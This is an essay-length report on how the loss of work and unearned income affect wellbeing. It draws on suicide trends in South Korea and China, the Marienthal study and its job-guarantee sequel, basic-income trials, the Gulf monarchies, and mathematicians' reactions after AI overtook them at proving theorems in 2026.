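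The pension explains only part of the decline in suicide among old people, which started around 2010, before the larger payments. *Time Trends and Predictions* attributes much of the improvement to a national prevention strategy adopted in 2004, more welfare facilities for old people and a 2011 restriction on access to lethal means. People now reaching old age also have more schooling and savings than those who reached it in the 1990s. Poverty has fallen more slowly than suicide. The share of people over 65 below the poverty line went from 43.2 percent in 2019 to 37.7 percent in 2024, and the average monthly pension is still only 737,000 won, or a little over $500, according to 김 (2026), in *65세 이상 1112만명, 인구 5명 중 1명꼴…삶 만족도는 1.8%p 뒷걸음*. *기초연금 등 지원금 영향… 노인빈곤율 첫 ‘30%대’* (2026), in the newspaper 서울신문, reports that public payments such as the basic pension have reduced old-age poverty considerably,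 but that it remains 2.7 times the OECD average.

A stronger test would compare people just over and just under 65, before and after 2014. Prevention campaigns and restrictions on access to means of suicide affected both groups, but only the older group received the pension. The basic pension seems likely to have saved lives, but this is unproven without such a comparison.

A pension earned over thirty or forty years of work doesn't help people who are only halfway through those years when a sudden change comes, but a government can start paying a basic pension within months. If AI made paid work scarce, people counting on future wages to fund their retirement would be in roughly the same position as the farmer with the son in Seoul.

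### Competition among the young

Many people blame South Korea's suicide rate on the pressure to get into a good university and a good job. This explanation fits recent trends better than earlier trends. In 2025 teenagers were the only age group whose rate rose, to 8.6 per 100,000, the highest since the series began. *Korea’s suicide crisis may be easing. For teens, it isn’t* (Choi, 2026) connects the rise with worries about school and careers, although an official quoted by Jun named psychiatric and family problems as major factors.

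Competition is a poor explanation for the large rise between 1995 and 2010. University entrance was already fiercely competitive in those years, yet the rate among boys aged 15 to 19 fell from 9.5 in the late 1980s to 7.6 in 2001–05. Even after the recent increase, teenagers have by far the lowest rate of any age group aged ten and over.

Suicide causes more than half of all deaths among Koreans in their teens and twenties, partly because the country has succeeded in preventing other deaths. Among men aged 20 to 24, suicide's share of deaths doubled from 11 to 22 percent between 1986–90 and 2001–05, even though their suicide rate fell, because they had become much less likely to die of other causes.

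### The fall in suicide in China

In the 1990s China's suicide rate was one of the highest in the world. *Suicide rates in China, 1995–99* (Phillips, Li and Zhang, 2002) estimated it at 23 per 100,000 people a year, or about 287,000 deaths. The rate was 25 percent higher among women than among men, a very unusual pattern that was mainly due to the many suicides among young rural women. The rural rate was three times the urban rate.

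*Suicide rates in China from 2002 to 2011* (Wang, Chan and Yip, 2014) reports that China's national suicide rate had fallen to 9.8 by 2009–11. A review covering China, India and Sri Lanka describes a remarkable fall among young rural Chinese women between 1995–99 and 2006–12, and a smaller one among rural men. *How marital events explain the suicide rate among Chinese* notes that women's overall rate dropped below men's. *The long-term changing patterns of suicide mortality in China* finds that the decline lasted from 1987 to 2020 and was fastest in the countryside, though it has slowed recently.

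The exact numbers are uncertain. China had no complete national death register, so researchers extrapolated from sample areas. *Safe Communities in China as a Strategy for Injury Prevention* reports rates of 15.7 for men and 18.0 for women from one such sample for 1990–2000. Phillips and colleagues got a higher figure partly because they added an estimate of unreported deaths. *How marital events explain the suicide rate* puts the fall over thirty years at only about 6 per 100,000, less than half the fall implied by the two estimates above.

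The decline in suicide is much more certain than its size. Registration probably improved over time, which would have made suicide appear to rise. Local records also show a decline. In Macheng, a city in central China, the rate among women aged 15 and over fell from 131.1 in 1984 to 21.9 in 2008, according to *Analysis of injury death trends among women in Macheng City, China, 1984-2008*.

Migration is the explanation most directly related to rapid change. A young wife in a village usually lived with her husband's family, had little money of her own and could not easily escape conflict. A factory job in a coastal city gave her an income and somewhere else to live. If this is why fewer young women died, then fast modernization protected them by freeing them from a harmful role. This explanation is consistent with deaths falling most among young rural women. But the decline seems to have begun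 by the late 1980s, before most of the migration.

Other explanations concern whether people survive a suicidal crisis. As incomes rose, more villages had a road and a hospital within reach, and lethal means became less available in rural homes. Sri Lanka had nothing like China's economic growth, but it restricted access to lethal means, and suicide deaths fell especially sharply among its young people. Part of China's decline may therefore have come from fewer people dying in moments of despair, rather than from fewer people reaching that point.

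This limits what we can learn from China about the speed of change. Like East Germany, China is a counterexample to the claim that fast change always raises suicide, but it doesn't show whether fast change made people more distressed.

Old people in China gained less than young women. Their suicide rates remain well above average, especially in the countryside. *Urban-rural inequalities in suicide among elderly people in China* found that the rates rose again for a time after 1993. The migration that let daughters-in-law escape may also have left ageing parents with no one to look after them, much as in South Korea.

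### Life satisfaction in China

*China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan, Switek and Wang, 2012) combines several surveys from a period in which consumption per person at least quadrupled. Life satisfaction fell from 1990 until some time between 2000 and 2005, then partly recovered. In the longest series, the average on a scale from 1 to 10 was about 7.3 in 1990, 6.5 in 2001 and 6.8 in 2007. The poorest third of people became much less satisfied, while the richest third became slightly more so.

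Easterlin and colleagues attribute the fall in satisfaction to urban unemployment, which rose from almost nothing to a serious level as state firms laid people off, and to the loss of the benefits tied to those jobs. Satisfaction began to recover as unemployment eased. They note that it followed a similar path in the formerly communist countries of Europe, where output collapsed. China's economy was booming, so the loss of secure work seems to have hurt people even as the country got richer.

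The series is least reliable at its start, because the 1990 survey reached only about a thousand people, most of them in cities, where state workers still had secure jobs. If their answers were unusually positive, the later fall would look too large. The safer conclusion is that satisfaction did not rise, which agrees with later surveys. In *How Does Inequality Affect the Residents’ Subjective Well-Being*, average happiness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.78 in 2010 and 3.87 in 2015, although the economy grew at least 7 percent every year.

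That is surprising for a country at China's level of income. Proto and Rustichini (2013), in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, found that satisfaction clearly rises with national income up to about $15,000 per person, and China was well below that until after 2010. One possible reason is that people judge their lives by comparison with others, as *Economic development and emotional well-being* explains, so growth does less for them if their neighbours get richer faster. *How income inequality affects the subjective well-being of rural residents?* identifies China's high inequality as a significant cause. Durkheim's theory of anomie would predict something similar, since rapid growth raises people's expectations.

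Suicide and life satisfaction could fall together partly because suicide is rare. A drop from 23 to 10 suicides a year per 100,000 people would raise average life satisfaction by little more than a thousandth of a point, even if each of the 13 people who didn't die had gone from the bottom of a ten-point scale to the top. A laid-off worker whose satisfaction falls from 7 to 5 lowers the average but will very probably never attempt suicide. Access to lethal means and emergency care also affects deaths without making anyone more satisfied. The early surveys mostly reached people in cities, while most suicides happened in villages, so the two series partly describe different people.

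## Income without work

South Korea's basic pension probably helped old people whose families no longer supported them, while laid-off workers in China became less satisfied with their lives even as the country got richer. Money and work may therefore protect people in different ways, but their effects are hard to separate because most people who lose a job also lose their pay. Governments could replace lost wages far more easily than lost jobs, so under shallow redundancy it would matter a great deal how well people live on money they don't work for.

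### Marienthal and the latent functions of work

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, grew up around a textile mill. The mill closed over the summer of 1929, and nearly every family suffered. Researchers from Vienna studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932 (Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, *The Marienthal Study*). They gathered records on 478 families, time sheets from 80 people and meal lists from 40 families (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

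Before they lost their jobs, the villagers of Marienthal ran clubs, followed politics closely and kept a busy workers' library. Once unemployed, they borrowed fewer books, read the newspapers less carefully and dropped out of most of their clubs, though they had whole days free. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* describes how the research team hid and timed people on the main street with a stopwatch. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. The women still had households to run, and the researchers considered them unpaid rather than unemployed. Mass unemployment mostly produced apathy in Marienthal, rather than the revolt many on the left had expected.

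The villagers were also extremely poor. Three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment payments, and people whose dogs disappeared no longer reported it because they assumed someone had eaten them. The families that Jahoda and colleagues classed as "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while those in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. A gap of roughly 9 to 15 schillings went with a large difference in outlook, so money must have mattered a good deal. Marienthal therefore can't show how people would have coped without work on a decent income.

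Marie Jahoda went on to develop a theory of what else they had lost. She argued that a job has one manifest function, which is pay, and five latent functions that nobody designed it to have:

- Time structure: a job divides up the day, the week and the year.
- Social contact: it brings regular dealings with people outside the family.
- Collective purpose: it makes people feel useful as part of something larger than themselves.
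- Status: other people respect someone who has a job.
- Activity: it gets people to do things they might not do if left to themselves.

Jahoda accepted that hobbies and volunteering provide some of this, but thought they rarely provide enough. She wrote that the unemployed "do not enjoy their 'leisure'" (quoted in Bähr, 2022).

The theory has done fairly well in surveys. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined the existing studies and found that employed people reported more of all five functions than unemployed people did. Each function separately predicted people's mental health, and together with money they explained 19 percent of the variation in mental health. That is a lot for a theory of this kind, but the causes may run both ways, since depression could also make someone feel idle, isolated and useless. A job doesn't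 have to be interesting to provide these benefits. In *The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, even unskilled manual workers reported more of them than people without jobs.

### The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began guaranteeing a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. People could refuse without losing their benefits, but nobody who completed the eight-week training turned down a job. Some took subsidized jobs with private employers, but most joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. A 60-year-old man who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years began documenting the history of Marienthal for the local museum.

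Kasy and Lehner helped to design the programme so that they could test it, and reported the results in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They paired the first 62 participants by similar sex, age, education, health and work history, then randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. One group was due to begin work in December 2020 and the other in April 2021. In February 2021, about 20 people from each group answered a survey. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, where higher is always better.

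| Outcome | Group still waiting | Group that started first | Chance of a gain this large if jobs made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.58 | 0.73 | 3% |
| All latent functions and money combined | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.1% |
| Social recognition (status) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Social inclusion | 0.52 | 0.76 | 8% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
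| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Depression symptoms | 0.64 | 0.69 | 31% |

Participants clearly felt better and more respected. In their conclusion, Kasy and Lehner also list time structure and collective purpose among the large gains, but chance could easily explain both. The gain in social inclusion looks large, but the estimate is very imprecise. The trial was so small that it could have missed real effects on these last three outcomes or on depression.

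The jobs also paid more than unemployment benefits, raising average income from €888 to €1,280 a month. Kasy and Lehner think this is unlikely to explain such large effects, but it is a 44 percent increase for people with very little money. Relief from financial strain accounts for nearly a third of the rise in the combined score, so money was certainly part of the benefit.

A year later, participants were still doing better than similar unemployed people in three nearby towns, though fewer than a third of the people in those towns answered the survey. The programme nearly eliminated long-term unemployment in the municipality. It raised public spending on each person by 28 percent over its three and a half years, which seems modest for that result.

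A trial among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh separated the effects of work and money more cleanly. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 people to a comparison group, a group that received weekly cash, or a group that received the same amount for doing a simple job. Work improved mental wellbeing substantially more than cash did. When the researchers offered more work without pay, 66 percent of the workers were willing to do it. Because these workers were poor, their willingness is strong evidence that they valued more than the wage. But refugees in the camps had little else to do, so the job may have helped mainly by relieving enforced idleness. People with money, friends and a free choice of activities might gain much less from it.

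### Payments that don't depend on work

The Great Smoky Mountains Study accidentally became a test of unconditional payments. In 1993, its researchers began yearly psychiatric interviews with 1,420 children in western North Carolina, about 350 of whom were American Indian. Three years later, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino and started paying every member an equal share of the profits, whether they worked or not. *Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology* (Costello et al., 2003) reports the effects on the children's mental health, and *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee et al., 2010) examines their schooling and their parents' work.

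*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) compared large lottery winners in Sweden with players who had the same chance of winning but won less or nothing. Cesarini and colleagues (2017) had already used Swedish tax records to see how winners' earnings changed. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, ran a randomized trial in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023 with people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes. A German charity, Mein Grundeinkommen, ran a similar trial from 2021 to 2024 with people of the same ages who lived alone on low or middle incomes, and published the results with its research partners in 2025.

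| Study | People studied | Payment | Mental health and satisfaction | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Cherokee dividends | About 350 American Indian children and 1,070 others | About $4,000 a year per adult on average, with no end date | Fewer behaviour problems in children whose families left poverty; no change in anxiety or depression | No clear change in parents' employment |
| Swedish lotteries | More than 3,300 players, 5 to 22 years after the draw | Prizes of very different sizes, many of them large | Higher life satisfaction; smaller effects on happiness and mental health | Earnings lower by about 1 percent of the prize each year |
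| OpenResearch | 1,000 recipients; 2,000 others who got $50 a month | $1,000 a month for three years | Less stress and distress in the first year, but not later | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week |
| German pilot | 122 recipients; 1,580 others who got no monthly payment | €1,200 a month for three years | Better mental health and higher life satisfaction | No change, at about 40 hours a week |

Hardly anyone used the money to stop working. Even in the OpenResearch trial, where recipients' own earnings fell by about $1,500 a year compared with the control group, most recipients worked almost as much as before. They spent the time freed by working less mainly on leisure.

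Winning the lottery had mostly positive but modest effects on wellbeing. In Sweden, each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Winners became slightly more satisfied and stayed that way for over a decade, which is some evidence against a simple reading of Durkheim, who thought that sudden wealth would unsettle people. Durkheim could reply that his theory concerns booms that upset a whole society's expectations, whereas a lottery changes one person's income and leaves everyone else's expectations unchanged.

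The Cherokee children are the most encouraging case. Before the casino opened, poor children had over 50% more psychiatric symptoms than children who had never been poor. When their families left poverty, their symptoms fell to the level of the never-poor children. Costello and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to parents having more time to supervise their children. But every Cherokee family got the same payment per person, and children whose families remained poor did not improve, so the families that left poverty may have differed in other ways, such as someone finding a job at the casino.

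Akee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing children according to how old they were when the payments began. In the poorest households, children who had the money for longer completed about one more year of school, and at 16 and 17 they were less likely to have committed a minor crime. A government cheque might not have had the same effect, because the tribe also owned the casino and decided how to share the profits, which gave the community more local control as well as more money. Sudden money could do harm too. *Positive income shocks and accidental deaths among Cherokee Indians* (Bruckner and colleagues, 2011) found that more people died in accidents in the months when the tribe made large payments.

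### Why some gains fade

In the OpenResearch trial, the improvement in mental health had disappeared by the second year. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller et al., 2024) ruled out even quite small lasting effects.

The gains probably faded because the first payments removed an urgent worry, such as overdue rent or an empty fridge, and people then got used to the higher income. They also took on new costs. Someone who moves to a better flat has a better home but less money left at the end of the month, and may soon worry about the new rent much as they did about the old one. Inflation also gradually reduced what the payments could buy, and by the end of the trial $1,000 bought only about as much as $850 had at the start. The approaching end of the payments is a less likely explanation, because two years of money remained when the gains began to fade.

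Money also leaves many causes of distress untouched, such as chronic illness and loneliness. This fits the Swedish results, where winners were more satisfied with their finances for many years but their mental health hardly changed. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, finds a similar contrast in surveys from many countries. Life satisfaction rises steadily with each percentage increase in income, but people in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives have an important purpose, apparently because more of them are religious. Measuring only life satisfaction could therefore overstate how well a secure income protects wellbeing.

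The German pilot seems to contradict this, because its recipients reported better mental health. The OpenResearch result deserves more weight because its trial was much larger. The German pilot had only 122 recipients, drawn from more than two million applicants. Those who missed out knew it, and disappointment may have led them to report worse mental health, which would have widened the gap between the groups. The German recipients were also single and had somewhat higher incomes than the Americans, so they may have had fewer crises to spend the money on.

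### Recipients in a working world

All these payments went to people in societies where work was still normal and needed. Most recipients kept their jobs, so the money came on top of the routine, company and respect they got from work. Anyone who quit could hope to find another job later. Their friends still went to work, and their children's schools still prepared pupils for careers. The trials are good evidence about the effects of extra money in a society where people work, but they provide very little evidence about a society in which nobody's work is needed, and larger samples would not solve this.

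It isn't obvious whether people would do better or worse in such a society. They would lose benefits of work that basic-income recipients never had to give up. But unemployed people suffer partly from the shame of not working when others expect them to, and that shame might disappear if nobody had a job.

Retirement gives some support to the more hopeful view. Paul and colleagues found that retired people lacked the latent functions almost as much as the unemployed did. Yet in *The need for work*, people outside the labour force, such as retirees, students and homemakers, did not report less status than employees. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found in *Changing Identity* that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Their days changed little, but they were no longer expected to have a job. Stevenson cites research in which low-income workers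 felt a greater sense of purpose after they retired.

Retired people, however, can feel that they have earned their rest by working, unlike a 20-year-old who has never been needed for anything. In Greenland, too, the children of the reform years fared much worse than the adults. Unemployment was also widespread in Marienthal, but after two years people there still did not regard it as normal. Their case is hard to interpret because they were also hungry, but it suggests that expectations about work don't change just because the work has gone.

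American housewives in the mid-twentieth century are another partial comparison. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food made much of their work unnecessary, while their husbands' wages supported them. According to Stevenson, standards rose first, with cleaner homes and more elaborate meals, and mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many women felt that the effort no longer had much point, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Friedan recommended education, civic life and, for many, a career. Benign AI would leave education and civic life open to people but not careers, at least not in their present form. It is also unclear how much careers helped, because American women's reported happiness fell in the decades when they entered paid work in large numbers.

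### The Gulf monarchies

The oil-rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the closest examples of whole societies living on income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Before oil, people on the coast lived by pearl diving, fishing, trade and herding. Pearl diving collapsed around 1930, when Japanese growers began selling cultured pearls and the Depression cut demand, so one of the most important roles disappeared before there was oil money to replace it. Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, and Abu Dhabi and Dubai followed in the 1960s. By 1986 Dubai's income per person was $19,270, among the highest in the world.

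Ruling families decided how to use the money, and citizens had little formal say. Citizens got free schooling and health care, help with housing and, above all, jobs. In Kuwait and Qatar, the state employs roughly four out of five working citizens, often with short hours and secure pay. Foreign workers fill most of the other jobs. Dubai already had three foreigners for every citizen in the 1980s. The change was fast and brought enormous material gains, but citizens kept their religion, language, rulers and tribal ties, and family background still largely determined a person's standing.

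On average, people in these countries seem to live reasonably well. The 2025 *World Happiness Report* puts life satisfaction in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 6.8 out of 10, almost the same as in Germany. But most residents of the UAE are foreigners, so the national average is weak evidence about the citizens who receive the oil money.

*The Dubai Community Psychiatric Survey* (Ghubash, Hamdi and Bebbington, 1992) covered 300 female citizens aged 15 to 65. Ghubash interviewed them at home in 1989 and 1990, using a standard psychiatric interview. By its criteria, 22.7 percent had a mental disorder, mostly depression or anxiety. Household income made no difference. The researchers concluded that affluence alone does not protect people, and suggested that rapid social change may have made all the women more vulnerable.

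The survey supports the first conclusion better than the second. Earlier studies using the same interview had found disorders in 8.7 percent of women in Edinburgh, 22.6 percent in Athens and 26.9 percent in two Ugandan villages. Dubai's rate was on the high side, but Athens had the same rate without an oil boom. Three-quarters of the cases in Dubai barely met the threshold, and Ghubash and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewer may have counted symptoms too readily. A single survey also can't show what people's health would have been without a change if everyone in the city lived through it.

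The team therefore tried to measure how much each woman's own life had changed. Bebbington, Ghubash and Hamdi (1993), in *The Dubai Community Psychiatric Survey*, developed a questionnaire about behaviour and attitudes in a wide range of situations to place women between traditional and modern ways of life. They expected more illness among women who had moved furthest from tradition, but Ghubash, Hamdi and Bebbington (1994), in *The Dubai Community Psychiatric Survey*, found no significant link. They did find more illness in the neighbourhoods that had changed the most and the least than in those in between.

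This is evidence against the idea that more change means more illness. Women in the least changed areas may have seen others move ahead without them, much as remote parts of Greenland eventually fared worst. Other differences between the neighbourhoods could also explain the pattern. For example, poorer health may have led some families to live where they did.

Family circumstances mattered more than money. In the 1992 results, 47 percent of women who lived alone with their children had a disorder, compared with 18.5 percent of those who lived with a husband and children. The rate was 39 percent among women whose husbands had another wife, and 18 percent among other married women. It was 25.4 percent among housewives and 13.3 percent among employed women. That fits Jahoda's theory, but healthier women may also have found it easier to get and keep a job, and few women in Dubai were employed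 at the time.

The survey left out men, which is a serious weakness when studying lost work. Oil replaced the work of divers, fishermen and herders, most of whom were men, while women's position depended mainly on marriage and children. A survey of men might have produced quite different results.

El Islam (2019), a psychiatrist writing about two Gulf countries, reports that citizens there placed little emphasis on achievement or productivity at work, so doctors and patients paid little attention to work when judging whether someone was ill or had recovered. If that is right, a society can stop measuring people by their output within a generation or two, which is roughly what Amodei hopes for when he writes of separating self-worth from economic value. But these societies already had other sources of standing in tribe, family and religion. People may find the change harder in countries where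 standing depends more on work.

El Islam also saw a great deal of conflict between generations, both among patients and in families generally. Mental illness appeared to become more common, but he attributes much of this to schooling. School exposed difficulties that had gone unnoticed, and families began to see disturbed behaviour as a psychological problem instead of a supernatural one. *Al Ain Community Psychiatric Survey* (Abou-Saleh, Ghubash and Daradkeh, 2001), a later study in the UAE, found a pattern of mental illness in line with the results of similar surveys elsewhere.

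The Gulf shows no sign of a mental health disaster among people whose income came from oil. But it is a limited test of life without work, because governments gave out much of the oil money through jobs. They had political reasons to do so, since a salary keeps citizens loyal to the state. Even an undemanding job gives someone colleagues, a title and a place to go in the morning. If those matter more than the usefulness of the work, governments might be able to preserve some of work's latent functions after AI has taken over most production. The Austrian programme also suggests this, though its organisers tried hard to find work that the municipality needed.

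The foreign workers make the comparison less reassuring. Citizens of Kuwait or Dubai may do little of the work, but they rank above a large number of people who do it for them and have far fewer rights, which probably helps to maintain the citizens' status. If machines did the work for everyone, most people would have nobody below them in this way. That would be fairer, but they would need some other source of status.

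## Mathematicians and Go players after AI overtook them

By November 2026, AI had overtaken research mathematicians at proving theorems, the achievement for which universities had mainly hired and promoted them. Most still had their jobs, which put them in a somewhat similar position to working citizens in Kuwait and Qatar, most of whom hold secure state jobs although the economy could manage without much of what they do. The mathematicians' case is probably the most direct evidence so far on how people react when AI surpasses them at work they love, because the change took months, AI itself caused it, and it left nobody in poverty. This evidence is very recent, but professional Go players lost to AI in 2016 and 2017, so their case gives some idea of what happens over a longer period.

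### July to November 2026

- In July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials, with an equation short enough for a tweet. Days later, on 24 July, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices," according to Howlett (2026), in *The summer AI ate math*.
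- In August, OpenAI's model Astra proved that nonsofic groups exist, which settled a well-known question in algebra from 1999. Tasmin, in *Mathematicians need to act*, responded by urging colleagues to stop collaborating with AI companies.
- On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth a million dollars each. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it, writes Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*
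- On 21 September, the company reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems. It had begun training the model on 28 August.
- On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts from across mathematics.
- In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The work took about six weeks. A month earlier, Tao had guessed that people and AI would get there around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

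AI companies chose the problems, the pace and the dates of release. Some mathematicians worked for these companies, but the profession had no say. By November, mathematicians had neither gained nor lost much money, but they had lost their role as the first to settle a question, and young people could no longer count on earning a permanent job by publishing proofs. Departments, seminars, journals and undergraduate teaching carried on. DeepTech expects demand for teaching to protect current students and postdocs for a few years.

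### The MIT survey

The best evidence on young mathematicians comes from a survey by Dora Woodruff and two other doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They planned to survey only their own department, for a letter about the trouble AI was causing, but the questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, most of them American, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered. The three published the results on 29 October, before the Riemann proof. The table uses figures from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

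| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The 70 percent is the share of people whose chance of staying fell by any amount, so someone whose chance dropped from 90 to 85 percent counts the same as someone who is about to leave. Radar Digital reports that 81 percent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 percent had already decided to.

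The sample is probably gloomier than young mathematicians in general. Nobody knows how many people saw the questionnaire, and those who were upset had more reason to fill it in. If people who had become less likely to stay were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, a true share of 44 percent would show up as 70 percent. Woodruff and her colleagues acknowledge that the sample is voluntary and not representative. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, has started another survey, also without claiming that it is rigorous. It includes questions about people's place in the profession and the economy, which could help to show whether the fear depends on job security.

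The MIT students also didn't measure depression or anxiety. Low motivation can be a symptom of depression, but it is also a sensible response to the news that AI may solve your thesis problem next month. When a student happily leaves for another field, mathematics loses someone, but nobody is necessarily worse off. The young colleague Woodruff described to Scientific American, who felt useless, sounds like a more serious case. A standard nine-question screening form for depression would have helped distinguish such cases.

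American science policy is another possible cause. In March 2025, soon after the US government changed how it funds science, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur asked 916 young biomedical scientists about their plans. *Before the Exodus?* reports that barely half were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they remembered feeling six months earlier. AAU, an association of American universities, notes that respondents gave both answers at the same time, so the fall depends on their memory. Harvard's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that the economists had approached more than 13,000 people. Only about 7 percent answered, so self-selection is a problem here too.

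Young American scientists were therefore already worried before AI overtook mathematicians. The MIT question covered only the period since mid-July, so the earlier policy changes can't directly explain the answers, though they may have left people closer to quitting. The two causes are also hard to separate because AI can serve as an excuse for cuts. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, complained in July that this was already happening (Quanta Magazine, *Live from ICM 2026*, 2026). Asking young historians or chemists at the same universities the same questions would be a useful check, because they face much of the same funding climate but AI has not yet overtaken them so completely.

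### Lost trust and missing rules

The survey's free-text answers contain more specific evidence about social cohesion. One research group showed a visitor a problem they had worked on for months, and they all agreed to tackle it without AI. A few days later he emailed them a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents wrote that they no longer discuss unfinished work at conferences or list future directions at the end of a paper. Some supervisors told students who came to them with a question to ask an AI instead.

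Many people use AI tools out of fear of falling behind. About 17 percent of respondents pay $200 a month of their own money for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. Respondents who use AI mostly rely on it to search the literature and find errors, but 54 percent have used it to prove particular results and 13 percent to write whole proofs.

More than half of respondents thought their department had responded badly. Most departments had no rules on how much AI-generated material a paper could contain or how a hiring committee should judge a candidate who used AI. This is close to what Durkheim meant by anomie, since the old standard of success had lost its authority within months and nobody had agreed on a new one. If these reports are typical, the damage to trust may be a bigger problem than low motivation, because mathematicians have long relied on sharing half-finished ideas.

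### Grief, excitement and refusal

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, has tenure and a large public audience, yet he told Thompson (2026) in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* that he felt "enormous grief." He explained it by citing a letter to Eratosthenes in which Archimedes expects later discoverers to add to his theorems. Strogatz reads the letter as an invitation to people like himself to continue work that nobody can finish in one lifetime. He feels that AI has interrupted this conversation between generations. He also said he feels exhilarated on some days.

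Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, cried after the October release and said, "They have annihilated my field of research." Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas, wrote that he no longer expects to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it," as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports. Neither man is likely to lose his income soon. They are only two prominent people, but their reactions suggest that people can feel a loss even when their income is secure.

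Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, wakes up every morning excited about the future of mathematics. *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, sorts his colleagues' reactions by the stages of grief. Buzzard has lost something too, because he had spent years leading a project to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic finished one first in September. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) takes a middle position. Baker finds AI a fantastic tool for himself "at this stage in my career," but wants mathematicians to protect what needs protecting before AI destroys it. His career stage matters because students don't yet have careers in which to enjoy the tool.

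Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, will not use AI at all, and says he will "die on that hill." Buzzard calls this attitude denial, which seems unfair, because Scholze doesn't appear to dispute what AI can do. He objects that nobody learns anything from some of its results. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun had a geometric explanation when they found an elliptic curve that broke an earlier record, but the newest record curves came with only equations.

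Outsiders may gain the most. Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture after professionals had failed for decades. Young people in Manus also gained positions when their elders lost authority. In mathematics, however, the youngest professionals seem to be among the main losers because, unlike their elders, they do not yet have permanent jobs.

### Does understanding answer the loss?

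Many mathematicians respond to the crisis with an argument from the topologist William Thurston's 1994 paper, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston held that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs are only one means to that end. On this view, AI has not taken over the central task. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A computer has confirmed every step, but when the proof appeared, people did not yet understand why it works. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere quickly began writing a version that people can follow.

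Klainerman gives the example of Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

Buzzard says experts have known for decades that the results which win prizes also bring new understanding. He is answering cynics who say that mathematicians began to value understanding only after AI beat them at proofs. He is probably right about prizes, but universities haven't hired people for the understanding they bring. Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that until the end of August 2026, being first to prove a theorem was the main standard for appointments and promotions. A young person who spent six years learning to meet that standard had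 good reason to take it seriously.

The MIT survey gives Thurston's view mixed support. Most respondents said they chose mathematics for deep understanding or for the creation and appreciation of beauty, and solving problems came third. But more than half would leave if the only work left was "proof digestion," turning machine proofs into something people can understand. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank holds, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley won't understand why the bridge has to be there. Apparently these people want to reach understanding through their own discoveries, and a clear explanation of someone else's doesn't replace that.

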